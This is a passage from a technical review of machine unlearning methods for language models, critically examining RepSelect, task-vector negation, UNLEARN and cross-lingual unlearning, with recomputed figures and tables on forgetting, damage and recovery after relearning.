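Luo and colleagues have better evidence that the contrast can protect knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics and tested how much general knowledge it kept, building the retain covariance from questions like those in the test. The original model averaged 25.8% across three sets of trivia questions. After fine-tuning, it scored 18.9% with b = 0, 21.2% with b = 0.5 and 22.7% with b = 0.8, while the average mathematics score fell only from 31.3% to 30.0%. But they ran each setting only once, and mathematics and trivia differ much more than two groups of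 invented authors do.

The same experiment suggests another explanation for ReGLU's gains in forgetting. Standard LoRA reached 23.6% on mathematics, and PiSSA, which starts BA from the leading singular directions of W₀ and uses no data at all, reached 29.7%. Most of the improvement over LoRA thus came from starting with a substantial part of the existing weights instead of zero. FILA likewise seems to speed up whatever the loss is doing. On the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion weights, it cut the training needed with gradient difference from 19.3 epochs to 7.8, but perplexity on ordinary text, which was 11.5 before unlearning, rose to 54.5 instead of 31.8. (Higher perplexity means worse predictions.)

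Kim and colleagues also found that quite different starting points can work equally well. VILA discards the average gradient, but when they built the importance score only from that gradient, log forget quality on Llama-2-7B with the inverted hinge loss averaged −0.6, the same as for VILA and far better than standard LoRA's −7.8. With gradient difference, however, VILA did much better, averaging −1.6 compared with −7.3 for the average-gradient score.

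Xiao and colleagues did not run ReGLU from a PiSSA initialization, which would keep the fast training but remove the comparison between the forget and retain sets. If that version's forget quality at 95% utility were close to −2.4, the covariance difference would have added little beyond speed.

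## RepSelect, editing outside the largest shared components

RepSelect takes nearly the opposite approach to ReGLU. Xiao and colleagues start their edit in directions where the forget set's activations spread much more than the retain set's, and these tend to be among the forget set's largest components. RepSelect finds the largest components and keeps the edit mostly out of them.

An earlier progress report from the same project, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, describes eight months of small experiments. Nearly every method raised the loss on the forget set, but further training usually restored the knowledge almost immediately. Sondej and colleagues now argue that ordinary unlearning edits directions that the forget and retain sets share, and that these edits damage the model and are easy to reverse.

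### The diagnosis

Their main analysis uses Llama-3.1-8B and the biology part of WMDP. They recorded the forget set's activations at the input of the feed-forward part (MLP) of layer 10 and computed 400 principal components, sorted by how much of the forget set's variance each explains. They report that the top 50 explain 36.4% of the retain set's variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 30.5% in Qwen3.5-9B.

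Sondej and colleagues examined what the components contain by applying the model's output matrix, which turns a direction into a ranking of words. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the top components gave broad terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", or common words such as "the" and "in". The 400th component gave meaningless fragments. They acknowledge that these fragments show only that no single word describes the low components.

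They also listed the forget sentences with the largest projection on each component. For the 400th component, two of the first three sentences state the same narrow fact about a rotavirus strain, which they take as a sign that low components are specific. But for the third component, two of the first three sentences also state the same fact, about botulism. Both lists were bound to contain forget-set facts because all the sentences came from the forget set.

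Finally, they measured where each method changes the weights. For the part of the change that lies along the 400 components, they calculated the share of its squared length in the top 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, this share was 33–41% for the baselines, 34% for further training on forget text, and about 6% for RepSelect, which is below the 12.5% expected from an evenly spread change. On Qwen3.5-9B, it was 50–62% for the baselines and the further training, and about 4% for RepSelect. Sondej and colleagues conclude that unlearning fails because it changes the weights in the same place as relearning.

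The overlap is unsurprising because both kinds of training add up forget activations, and about half of those activations' measured variance is in the top 50 components. RepSelect's low share is also unsurprising because the method is designed to damp those components.

### What the variance ratio shows

Sondej and colleagues write that the top directions are not forget-specific at all, citing the ratio of forget variance to retain variance, which falls from about 4 in the top tier to about 1.3 in the bottom one. Read literally, this ratio implies the opposite, because forget variance is highest relative to retain variance in the top directions. The table shows their measurements for Llama-3.1-8B. The last row and last column are calculated from those measurements and the number of coordinates in each activation (4,096).

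| Forget components | Share of forget variance (%) | Share of retain variance (%) | Ratio | Retain variance per direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 0.45 |
| 11–30 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.18 |
| 31–100 | 14.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 101–300 | 17.2 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 301–400 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| All others | 35.1 | 72.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The ratio divides each tier's share of the forget variance by its share of the retain variance. High ratios are partly a result of the sorting, because directions chosen for their large forget variance will usually have them. The directions outside the 400 hold twice as large a share of the retain variance as of the forget variance, so by this measure the low-variance directions are less specific to the forgotten data.

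The 36.4% also can't be a share of all the retain variance, because the top 100 directions hold only 14.4% of it. Sondej and colleagues probably divided by the variance in all 400 directions, which is 27.8% of the total. The top 50 hold about 10% of the total, and 10% is about 36% of 27.8%. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 41% instead of 30.5%, so this explanation is not certain.

A weaker form of the diagnosis survives. Retained activations spread twelve times as much along each of the top ten directions as along each of the last hundred measured, so a change of the same size does far more damage at the top. We can estimate what this means for a plain gradient edit, which changes a layer's weights in proportion to a forget activation. Let fᵢ and rᵢ be the shares of forget and retain variance along direction i. The squared change in the output on retained text, relative to that on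 forget text, is then roughly

Σ fᵢrᵢ / (Σ fᵢ)²

where the sums run over the directions that the edit uses. If we spread each row of the table evenly over its directions, this is 0.00134 for an edit that uses all of them and 0.00056 for one that leaves out the top 400. Dropping these directions cuts the damage by more than half for the same effect on forget text, even though they are the more forget-specific ones. The top ten explain most of the difference, since they cause about 65% of the damage and contribute only 19% of the effect.

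This estimate ignores correlations between directions and variation within each row. But it supports another of the paper's claims, that each low-variance direction carries a weak forgetting signal but together they carry a lot.

Sondej and colleagues also guarantee that retained behaviour won't change to the extent that retained activations lie in the suppressed directions. In the table, the top 400 directions hold only 28% of the retain variance. RepSelect damps 512, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the variance, which lies in directions RepSelect can still edit. If the damage is small, that must be because the edit is spread thinly over directions that retained text uses only a little.

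### Topic directions and fact directions

DOGE builds its direction by subtracting the retain average from the forget average. Sondej and colleagues computed this difference, which they call a steering vector, for three smaller models and compared it with the principal components. Its cosine similarity with the ten highest-variance components was 22 to 75 times its similarity with the ten lowest. In every model and layer tested, forget sentences activated the high-variance components more strongly than retained sentences did. Retained sentences activated the low-variance components more strongly.

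The difference of averages therefore points mostly into the region that RepSelect avoids. Sondej and colleagues describe this region both as what the two sets share and as what broadly distinguishes them. Both descriptions can be true if the topic "virus" appears in both sets but more often in the forget set. A direction for that topic separates virology from other biology, but editing along it affects harmless virology as much as hazardous virology.

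The variance ratio doesn't measure what separates one virology fact from another. The retain set for this experiment consists of web pages about biology in general. Testing whether the low components hold the hazardous facts would require comparing hazardous statements with harmless ones about the same viruses.

Even if the low components hold the facts, an edit there may not survive relearning. Sondej and colleagues prove that if relearning changes the weights by a multiple of the original forget gradient, only a calculable share of that change falls outside the top directions. They infer that the rest, which lies within the top directions, can't interfere with the unlearning. But relearning can restore an answer without undoing the edit, so the proof can't replace a relearning test. Suppose a layer has the weights (0, 1) and a forget text gives the activation (3, 1), so the output is 1.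 An edit along the second axis sets the weights to (0, 0), and the output falls to 0. If relearning then raises the first weight to 1/3, the output is 1 again, although the second weight is still 0.

### One pass and a damped gradient

RepSelect edits the weight matrices of every MLP. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, so that behaviour the model normally suppresses appears in its activations. With the adapter active, it sums the gradients over the whole forget set without changing any weights. It then discards the adapter, damps the leading components of each summed gradient, and applies the result in a single step of gradient ascent.

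The summed gradient has the form Σ gₜaₜᵀ, so its SVD gives leading directions for both the activations and the output gradients. Sondej and colleagues found that computing the activation covariance separately gave no improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 activation directions from the SVD and from the covariance overlap by 65%, and the variance ratio falls similarly, from 3.9 to 1.2.

For an activation a, the damping formula is

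a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(vᵢᵀa)vᵢ

where the sum runs over the top k directions vᵢ, λᵢ measures the strength of each, and λ_min is the smallest of the k values. By default k is 512. If three directions have strengths 9, 4 and 1, the activation (3, 2, 1) becomes (0.33, 0.5, 1). Nothing changes outside the top k, and the weakest direction inside it also stays the same. Because the gradient is a sum of products, RepSelect can apply the formula directly to the rows and columns of the gradient matrix.

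In the default version, damping both sides acts as a single, stronger protection rather than two separate ones. As the appendix shows, a matrix is diagonal in its own singular directions, so damping either side rescales the same singular values. If these are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and k is 3, damping one side gives 2, 2, 2 and 1, while damping both gives 0.5, 1, 2 and 1. With both sides damped and k = 512, the edit is therefore strongest around the 512th direction and weaker in the directions before and after it.

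### The variant that uses retained data

In the main experiments, the directions come from the forget set alone, with no contrast against the retain set. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that takes the SVD of the gradient on the retain set and divides by the squared singular values on both sides. These squares approximate the variances of the retained activations and output gradients.

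Dividing by the retain variance follows from a trade-off. If a change e along one direction raises the forget loss by ge and causes re²/2 of damage, the best change is e = g/r. In the matrix version, given in the appendix, the best update is Σ_g⁻¹GΣ_a⁻¹, where G is the forget gradient and Σ_a and Σ_g are the retain covariances of the activations and output gradients. This update relies on a second-order approximation of the damage, and RepSelect applies it only within the top k directions.

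In the two-axis example used for ReGLU, the retain variance is 40 times as large on the shared axis as on the specific one, so a raw edit of 3.2 along the shared axis and 1 along the specific axis becomes 0.08 and 1.

With this squared damping, directions from the retain set beat directions from the forget set on three of the five datasets, for all three models. The largest reported gap was on RWKU, the benchmark about real people, where Qwen3.5-9B's answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with retain directions and 37.5% with forget directions. On the two WMDP datasets, the two sources differed by at most 0.8 points. Damping both sides also beat damping either side alone in 14 of 15 cases.

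Retained data therefore help the method when the target is a person or a behaviour, but barely help when it is hazardous knowledge. The variant also requires a retain set, whereas the paper claims as an advantage of RepSelect that it needs none.

### Which parts matter

The most direct test of the low-variance idea restricts the edit to one band of forget-gradient components at a time. Editing lower-variance bands generally removed more knowledge, and relearning restored less of it. On Qwen3.5-9B with abusive text, editing some higher-variance bands removed more at first, but the removal didn't last as well. This test is much stronger evidence for the choice of directions than the variance ratio, because it changes where the edit is made and measures the result.

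Without damping, gradient ascent failed to unlearn within the allowed damage. Varying the number of damped components between 128 and 1,024 made little difference. Making several passes through the forget set did not consistently improve results.

Removing the temporary adapter made no difference on WMDP but reduced the improvement on the other three datasets by 14–66%. Sondej and colleagues explain that models readily output biology knowledge but mostly suppress abusive or flattering answers, so the adapter is needed for the gradient to target those answers. The adapter also changes which directions RepSelect damps. The top 50 directions overlapped by only about half with those found without it, although they were fairly stable across different ways of training the adapter.

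### Filtering weights or filtering activations

Earlier methods often protected retained knowledge by choosing which individual weights an edit could change. Sondej and colleagues compared this approach with filtering in activation space, using much simpler facts. In Llama-3.2-1B, they calculated the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the gradients for other statements.

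The cosine similarity reached 84% for other countries' capitals. It was about 50% for German and Spanish translations of the same fact, and weak for Russian and Portuguese ones. Statements of a different kind, such as "water contains hydrogen", overlapped by 7–10%. So the gradient for this fact was more similar to those for other facts phrased the same way than to those for the same fact in another language.

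They then tried to make the model forget France's capital without disturbing its knowledge of Spain's, using Italy's capital to decide which parts of the update to block. Blocking individual weights reduced the damage to the Spanish fact but didn't eliminate it. Blocking whole rows and columns worked much better, lowering the damage from 33% to 5% of the effect on a paraphrase of the French fact.

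Suppose, for example, that the facts about Italy and Spain both have the activation (1, 0), but their output gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The Italian update then changes only the upper left weight of a two-by-two matrix, and the Spanish update only the lower left one. Blocking changes to the upper left weight would therefore protect only the fact about Italy. Blocking changes to the whole left column protects both facts, because that column corresponds to the activation coordinate they share.

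This illustration is relevant to the dispute between ReGLU and the methods that score single weights because it compares the two kinds of filter directly. It covers only three countries and a slice of one matrix, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be for hazardous knowledge.

### Results after relearning

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Three of the five datasets concern knowledge (WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and RWKU) and two concern tendencies (flattery, and abusive answers about animals). The baselines were gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the words to be forgotten.

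The damage limit for every method was a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 between the original and edited models' predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages. Each method got 30 tuning runs for each model and dataset to minimize the answer probability after relearning. This was generous to the baselines, which weren't designed for this test.

RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best baseline did in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of ten times. In a run on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP biology, the probability after relearning was 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect, so RepSelect's drop of 13.0 points was 6.5 times NPO's drop of 2.0. The published averages use the best ten of each method's 30 runs, but the median runs ranked the methods in the same order. A version of NPO designed to resist relearning ended at 15.6%, no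 better than ordinary NPO.

When the best baseline has almost no effect, a method can beat it by a large ratio and still have only a small effect. The next table gives per-token answer probabilities (%) from separate runs on two of the datasets.

| | Original, before relearning | RepSelect, before relearning | RepSelect, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 16.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
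| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 6.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 15.6 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 12.8 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

The biology results are strong. But on animal abuse, the unlearned models were more likely to give the harmful answers after relearning than the original models were before it. Relearning also made the original models more likely to give those answers, and the RepSelect models remained less likely to do so than the relearned originals, by about 13% in the paper's example.

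Sondej and colleagues reply that such a reduction applies to every token, so a 50-token answer keeps only about 0.1% of its original probability. This is correct for one exact answer, but a model can phrase an abusive answer in many ways, and the total probability of an abusive answer may have fallen much less.

The biology evaluation also covered text that Llama writes unaided. After relearning, ROUGE-1 recall, which ignores word order, was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for the best baseline and 16.9% for RepSelect. RepSelect's advantage is still clear, but smaller than in the probability results.

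The biology test is also less demanding than the usual WMDP setup, where unlearning must generalise from a sample of papers. Sondej and colleagues used short paraphrases of the tested facts, three for each of 189 questions, so every fact in the evaluation was also in the forget set. They say that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage. All the methods received the same paraphrases, so the comparison is fair, but it measures how well they remove a known list of facts.

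RepSelect is also fast. A full search took a median of 3.6 hours, compared with 4.9 hours for the baselines. A single run takes 5 to 20 minutes, which the paper compares with a median of about five hours for a baseline's search, although that search consists of 30 runs.

### Other ways to recover the knowledge

The remaining tests cover people with different kinds of access. In one, someone who can only write prompts tries to bring the knowledge back by including a few examples. On biology questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.7% without unlearning, 14.8% after SimNPO (the best baseline) and 0.1% after RepSelect. Qwen3.5-9B scored 16.3% without unlearning and zero after RepSelect. Scores on animal abuse were also lowest after RepSelect, though RMU came close on Qwen with 0.9%.

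The near-zero biology scores are odd, because a model that didn't know the answers would still guess about a quarter of them correctly if the questions have four options. The scoring probably counts answers that name none of the options as wrong, which would also explain why the unedited Qwen model scores below 25%. If so, the edited models have largely stopped giving valid answers to these questions. A model retrained without the forget set would still give valid answers, but a tuning search that rewards the lowest possible score doesn't distinguish between missing knowledge and invalid answers.

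In another test, a recovery attempt designed using knowledge of how RepSelect works restored less of the removed knowledge than ordinary relearning did in all four combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on biology, it brought the answer probability to 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary relearning.

The appendix adds four more tests for that model and dataset. Compressing the weights to lower precision, which can undo some unlearning methods, left the answer probability at about 2.0%. Further training on harmless biology pages or unrelated Wikipedia text brought it to at most 2.1%, and a second recovery attempt tailored to the method brought it to 2.7%. Training on related hazardous material still raised it the most, to 3.8% in these runs.

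### What the damage limit misses

Under the standard damage limit, average MMLU accuracy fell from 64.0% to 63.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and by at most half a percentage point on the other two models. The edited Llama also seems to have mostly kept its ability to write about biology. When it continued ordinary biology web pages, its ROUGE-1 recall was 30.8%, compared with 31.3% before editing.

Sondej and colleagues then varied the limit from 0.003 to 0.3 on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP biology. Even under the strictest limit, RepSelect's answer probability after relearning was 7.7%, lower than any baseline's under the loosest limit, so its lead doesn't depend on where they set the limit. However, they did not retune the methods for each setting.

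The same experiment shows that edits that move Wikipedia text equally can do different amounts of damage. Under limits up to 0.03, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy was one to three points below the original model's, but under the loosest limit it fell to 49.4%, while the baselines stayed at about 68–72%. The original model scored 71.3% in this experiment, so the test settings must have differed from those of the main one. An edit that avoids the most heavily used directions will move ordinary text relatively little, so the Wikipedia measure may understate its effect on less common knowledge.

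The paper doesn't break MMLU scores down by subject. For RWKU, Sondej and colleagues also recorded answers to 275 questions about people the model should still know. These answers would measure collateral forgetting, but the comparison of methods doesn't include them.

### The objection to inserted knowledge

Sondej and colleagues avoid both MUSE and TOFU because tests on freshly inserted knowledge may exaggerate how well unlearning lasts (Deeb and Roger, 2024).

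The concern is plausible. A model learns the TOFU authors from one set of questions in a short final stage of training, so an unlearning method may only have to reverse a recent and fairly compact change. It learns about viruses from many documents that use different words and include related facts, which may give it several ways to produce the same answer. *RepSelect* doesn't test this explanation, since none of its experiments compare the same method on inserted and original knowledge.

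If the objection holds, it affects claims about permanence more than claims about precision. The main results for DOGE, ReGLU and UUE are on TOFU and include no relearning test, so they don't measure permanence. The damage these methods do to knowledge of retained authors is still informative, because a method that can't separate two groups of invented authors is unlikely to do better with real virology.

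Avoiding TOFU also means there is no retrained model to compare with. We don't know whether an answer probability of 2% is close to that of a model that never learned the facts or far below it, or how much of the rise to 3.8% comes from new learning.

One could mix some invented facts into the ordinary text early in a small model's training, and train a second copy without them. Relearning could then start from both models. This would keep the exact comparison that TOFU allows and avoid most of the objection.

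### How far the evidence reaches

RepSelect edits only MLP matrices. In the appendix, Sondej and colleagues report a similar pattern of variance in the attention part of layer 10, where the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.0, but they leave edits there to future work. Only the relearning test covers all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The prompting test and the first test designed around the method cover two models and two datasets, and the remaining recovery tests cover one model and one dataset.

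No other group seems to have published a replication. The closest is an earlier version of the work by Sondej and colleagues, presented at ICML 2026. It covered two datasets and four models, including Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and reported reductions 4 to 50 times as large as the best baseline's.

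## Subtracting directions from the weights themselves

RepSelect and the methods before it use activations or gradients to compute a change in the weights. An older approach trains the model a little further on the unwanted data, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. That direction comes from the difference between the weights before and after this training, so finding it requires no retain set.

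### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this displacement a task vector. If θ_pre stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it, then

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

and the edited model has the weights

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

where λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose a model outputs w·x and has the weights (1, 2). Fine-tuning on the unwanted data moves them to (3, 2.5), so τ is (2, 0.5), and λ = 0.5 gives the edited weights (0, 1.75). For the unwanted input (1, 0), the output is 1 at first, 3 after fine-tuning and 0 after the edit. For the retained input (0, 1), it is 2, then 2.5, then 1.75. In a linear model like this one, negation spares a retained input only to the extent that fine-tuning did.

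Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They made each model forget eight image classification tasks, one at a time, and used the general image benchmark ImageNet as a control. For each edit, they chose the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the model's original ImageNet accuracy. These are the average accuracies (%) for the largest model.

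| | Target tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Negative task vector | 19.0 | 72.9 |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer. When both vectors reduced ImageNet accuracy equally, the random vector lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points and the task vector lowered it by 45.8, so the direction matters. A random vector is a weak control, though, and the task vector of a different task would have been a stronger one.

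Task vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular. The largest similarities were among digit-reading tasks and between two sets of satellite images. Adding the vector for handwritten digits sometimes improves a model's reading of house numbers, so subtracting it would probably worsen it. The ImageNet control does not test digit reading, so it is a weak test of collateral forgetting.

Accuracy on the handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that could not tell digits apart would score about 10%, so the edited model's answers still depend on which digit it is given. It now avoids the right answer, much as gradient ascent can turn a classifier's weight vector away from a class that the earlier layers still separate from the others.

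Negation also worked worst on tasks where fine-tuning improved accuracy least. On SUN397, a set of photographs of places, fine-tuning raised accuracy by only 14 points, and subtracting the vector lowered accuracy from the original 68.3% to just 50.8%. Removing ImageNet classes that overlapped with the target hardly changed this result. The ability to identify celebrities, the task closest to a privacy request, was also harder to remove than the ability to read text in images, and fine-tuning had likewise improved it only slightly. Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for unlearning because the knowledge people want removed is often knowledge the model already has.

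Ilharco and colleagues' language experiment removed a tendency to produce toxic text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This lowered the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector changed neither number. But because the toxic training texts were all online comments, the vector reflects that genre as well as toxicity. Subtracting the difference between a model trained on toxic comments and one trained on harmless comments would cancel much of the genre's effect. Ilharco and colleagues had trained both models, but their main comparison doesn't include this edit.

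Obtaining the vector for negation requires fine-tuning on the unwanted data, so the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) is misleading when it states that negation needs no negative training examples. The survey also describes a use closer to knowledge removal, in which Ni and colleagues subtract the weights for outdated facts before fine-tuning a model on new ones.

Stronger negation does more damage to other tasks. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured this in edits that transfer a task direction from one image model to another. At λ = 0.5, the edit lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and 1.7 on ImageNet. Raising λ to 1 lowered it by a further 12.2 points on the target and 5.0 on ImageNet. Beyond that strength, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell in parallel. Near complete erasure, removing the last eight points of target accuracy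 also lowered accuracy on the control task by 25 points.

### UNLEARN

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including skills that the unwanted task shares with other tasks. In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2025) try to remove the shared part before subtracting the rest.

They first replace all the model's weights with random ones. Then they train the first layer on the unwanted task while the others stay frozen, freeze it when the validation loss stops falling, and move on to the next layer. In each layer, they train only the attention matrices, writing each as a product of two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 16. This gives a task matrix T for every attention matrix in the model.

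They do the same for a related task that the model should keep. From each singular vector of T they subtract its projections on the related task's singular vectors, and they rebuild the matrix with the original singular values. The result is T′, the part of T that the related task does not use. The edit is

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 it subtracts the whole task matrix, and at α = 1 only the part specific to the task. If S = T − T′ is the shared part, the same formula reads W′ = W − T′ − (1 − α)S. The edit therefore always removes T′ in full, and α is the fraction of the shared part that it spares. Suppose T has one singular vector, (0.6, 0.8), with strength 10, and the related task uses the direction (1, 0). The task then contributes (6, 8), of which (6, 0) is shared and (0, 8) is specific. With α = 0.75, the edit subtracts (1.5, 8).

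Lizzo and Heck edit Llama-2-70B using a task matrix from a network trained from random weights, which makes their results puzzling. Ilharco and colleagues could subtract one model's weights from another's because both came from the same pre-trained network. There is no reason to expect a network trained from random weights to represent a task in the same coordinates as Llama-2-70B. Subtracting its task matrix should then do little more than subtracting a random matrix of the same size, yet Lizzo and Heck report large and selective effects. Either their description omits something or the matrices line up for a reason not yet explained.

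The formula also doesn't specify whether the singular vectors come from the input or output side of T. If they come from the output side, T′ can still respond to the related task's inputs, just as ReGLU's orthogonality loss allows an edit to add something new to retained activations.

In a preprint of the same paper, Lizzo and Heck (2024) tried four combinations of a target task and a neighbouring task. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, NarrativeQA contains questions about books and film scripts, and NaturalQuestions contains questions that people typed into Google. Each cell gives the score (%) on the target, then on the neighbour.

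| Target / neighbour | Before | Subtracting T | Subtracting T′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K / arithmetic | 48.3 / 99.1 | 1.7 / 63.3 | 8.7 / 95.6 |
| Arithmetic / GSM8K | 99.1 / 48.3 | 2.8 / 8.7 | 82.5 / 46.1 |
| NarrativeQA / NaturalQuestions | 77.8 / 68.0 | 11.8 / 26.3 | 13.5 / 62.8 |
| NaturalQuestions / NarrativeQA | 68.0 / 77.8 | 14.2 / 41.9 | 14.7 / 70.3 |

For GSM8K, the published version adds results for intermediate values of α. At α = 0.75, the model scored 4.5% on GSM8K and 87.8% on arithmetic. With Knowledge Unlearning, an earlier method based on gradient ascent, it scored 4.3% on GSM8K but only 48.7% on arithmetic. Scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

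In the second row, the skill to be removed is part of a skill the model should keep. Solving word problems requires arithmetic, so nearly everything in the arithmetic matrix is also in the GSM8K matrix. Removing the shared part leaves little to subtract, and the model keeps 83% of its original arithmetic score. Lizzo and Heck explain the failure this way, and the published version reports that no value of α separated the two skills.

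The two question-answering tasks gave the best results. Sparing the shared part restored 28 to 37 points on the neighbour and less than two points on the target. But the edit probably removed the skill of answering one kind of question, not particular facts. Lizzo and Heck trained each task matrix on 60% of a dataset and tested the edited model on a different 20%. Most of the facts in the test questions were presumably absent from the training questions, yet the model could no longer answer them. Its score on MMLU, which also tests factual knowledge, stayed within two points of the original. Removing a skill suits the purpose given in the published version, which was to drop skills that a calculator or another external tool performs better, but it differs from making a model forget a list of facts about one person.

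### Forgetting in one language

TOFU does test the removal of particular facts. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck use a translated version to test whether facts a model has forgotten in one language remain available in another. The data come from their larger study, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (January 2026). They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples in each version and accepted 93% to 99% of them.

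They then removed 20 of the 200 authors in one language and tested the model in the others. The table gives forget quality for Llama 3 with eight billion weights, followed by utility as a share of the original model's utility in the test language. Lizzo and Heck count a forget quality above 0.1 as success.

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
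| English | 0.26 / 97% | 0.20 / 86% | 0.25 / 85% | 0.04 / 69% | 0.17 / 78% |
| Spanish | 0.18 / 88% | 0.27 / 98% | 0.19 / 89% | 0.0001 / 47% | 0.04 / 68% |
| Hindi | 0.002 / 69% | 0.00004 / 64% | 0.0000009 / 65% | 0.15 / 94% | 0.09 / 83% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.11 / 82% | 0.07 / 79% | 0.05 / 79% | 0.15 / 91% | 0.19 / 91% |

Forgetting carried over well between English, Spanish and Italian, but badly from Hindi. An edit made in Hindi met the criterion only in the script that Lizzo and Heck had used for it. With the language and facts held constant, unlearning in Hindi's usual script gave a forget quality of 0.002 in English, while unlearning in Hindi written in Latin letters gave 0.11. So the subspace that UNLEARN finds contains information about the script of the questions as well as their content.

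The Hindi row also shows that damage can spread further across languages than forgetting does. English utility fell by 31%, but the model's English answers about the forgotten authors were still easy to distinguish from those of a model that had never learned about them. An edit that isolated the facts would have removed them in English too, with little loss of utility.

Lizzo and Heck conclude that the information remains accessible by other routes. That is likely, but forget quality can't establish it, because a damaged model also scores low. After unlearning in Spanish, the model had lost more than half of its utility in Hindi, so its poor forget quality there may come from broken answers rather than from facts that remain in the model. The share of correct answers in each language would distinguish these explanations, but the published tables don't include it. The January study also describes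 forget quality as a comparison with the original model. By that definition, a high value would mean that nothing had changed. The October paper correctly describes it as a comparison with the retrained model.

UNLEARN was the only method in the January comparison that met the criterion across languages, but some of the baseline results look wrong. After unlearning in Spanish with gradient difference, the unrelated models Mixtral and Aya 23 have identical utility to four decimal places in both English and Spanish, and nearly identical p-values. The failure of the other methods therefore needs to be confirmed.

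To explain the pattern, Lizzo and Heck split the task matrices for the different languages into a shared subspace and a remainder specific to each language. Removing the shared subspace caused forgetting in every language while utility stayed strong. Removing one language's remainder caused forgetting in that language and barely affected the others. They infer that the facts are stored mainly in the shared subspace, though they report these results only in a figure.

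The second result complicates that inference. If the shared subspace held the facts and was enough to answer in Hindi, removing the Hindi remainder should not have broken the Hindi answers. More likely, a Hindi answer depends on both parts, and removing either one breaks it. Removing the remainder also leaves the facts available in English by design, so it blocks access in Hindi without erasing them. The shared subspace may also include the skill of answering TOFU's questions, because the procedure separated it from unrelated control tasks but not from questions about retained authors. Removing a shared subspace extracted from retained authors instead would show how much of the original subspace is specific to the forgotten authors.

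Unlearning in several languages at once often helps with distant scripts. In Aya 23, forget quality in Chinese was 0.046 after unlearning in English alone and 0.124 after unlearning in every language except Chinese, the same as after unlearning in Chinese directly. Lizzo and Heck report an improvement for every language, but Aya 23's forget quality in Spanish was higher after unlearning in English alone (0.248) than after the combined edit (0.165).

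Forgetting in one language only is also hard to define. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a benchmark with ten languages, omits the retrained model for this case. Training that model on the target facts in the other nine languages might also teach it those facts in the tenth, while leaving them out of all ten would violate the requirement to keep them in the nine.

### The straight line from original to unlearned model

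Subtracting λτ moves a model's weights along a straight line, and λ sets how far. Ilharco and colleagues also tried the line from the original model to one trained by gradient ascent. Points partway along that line gave a better trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation did, although the gradient ascent model itself was useless.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, published in July, examined such lines for language models. With θ₀ for the original weights and θᵤ for the unlearned ones, they tested models at

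θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

for values of t from 0 to 1. Their methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, and their benchmarks included TOFU and MUSE (news articles and books). Forgetting did not build up evenly. The model often behaved like the original for much of the way and then forgot strongly within a short stretch. Cheng and Amiri show this in graphs and give no general value of t at which it happens.

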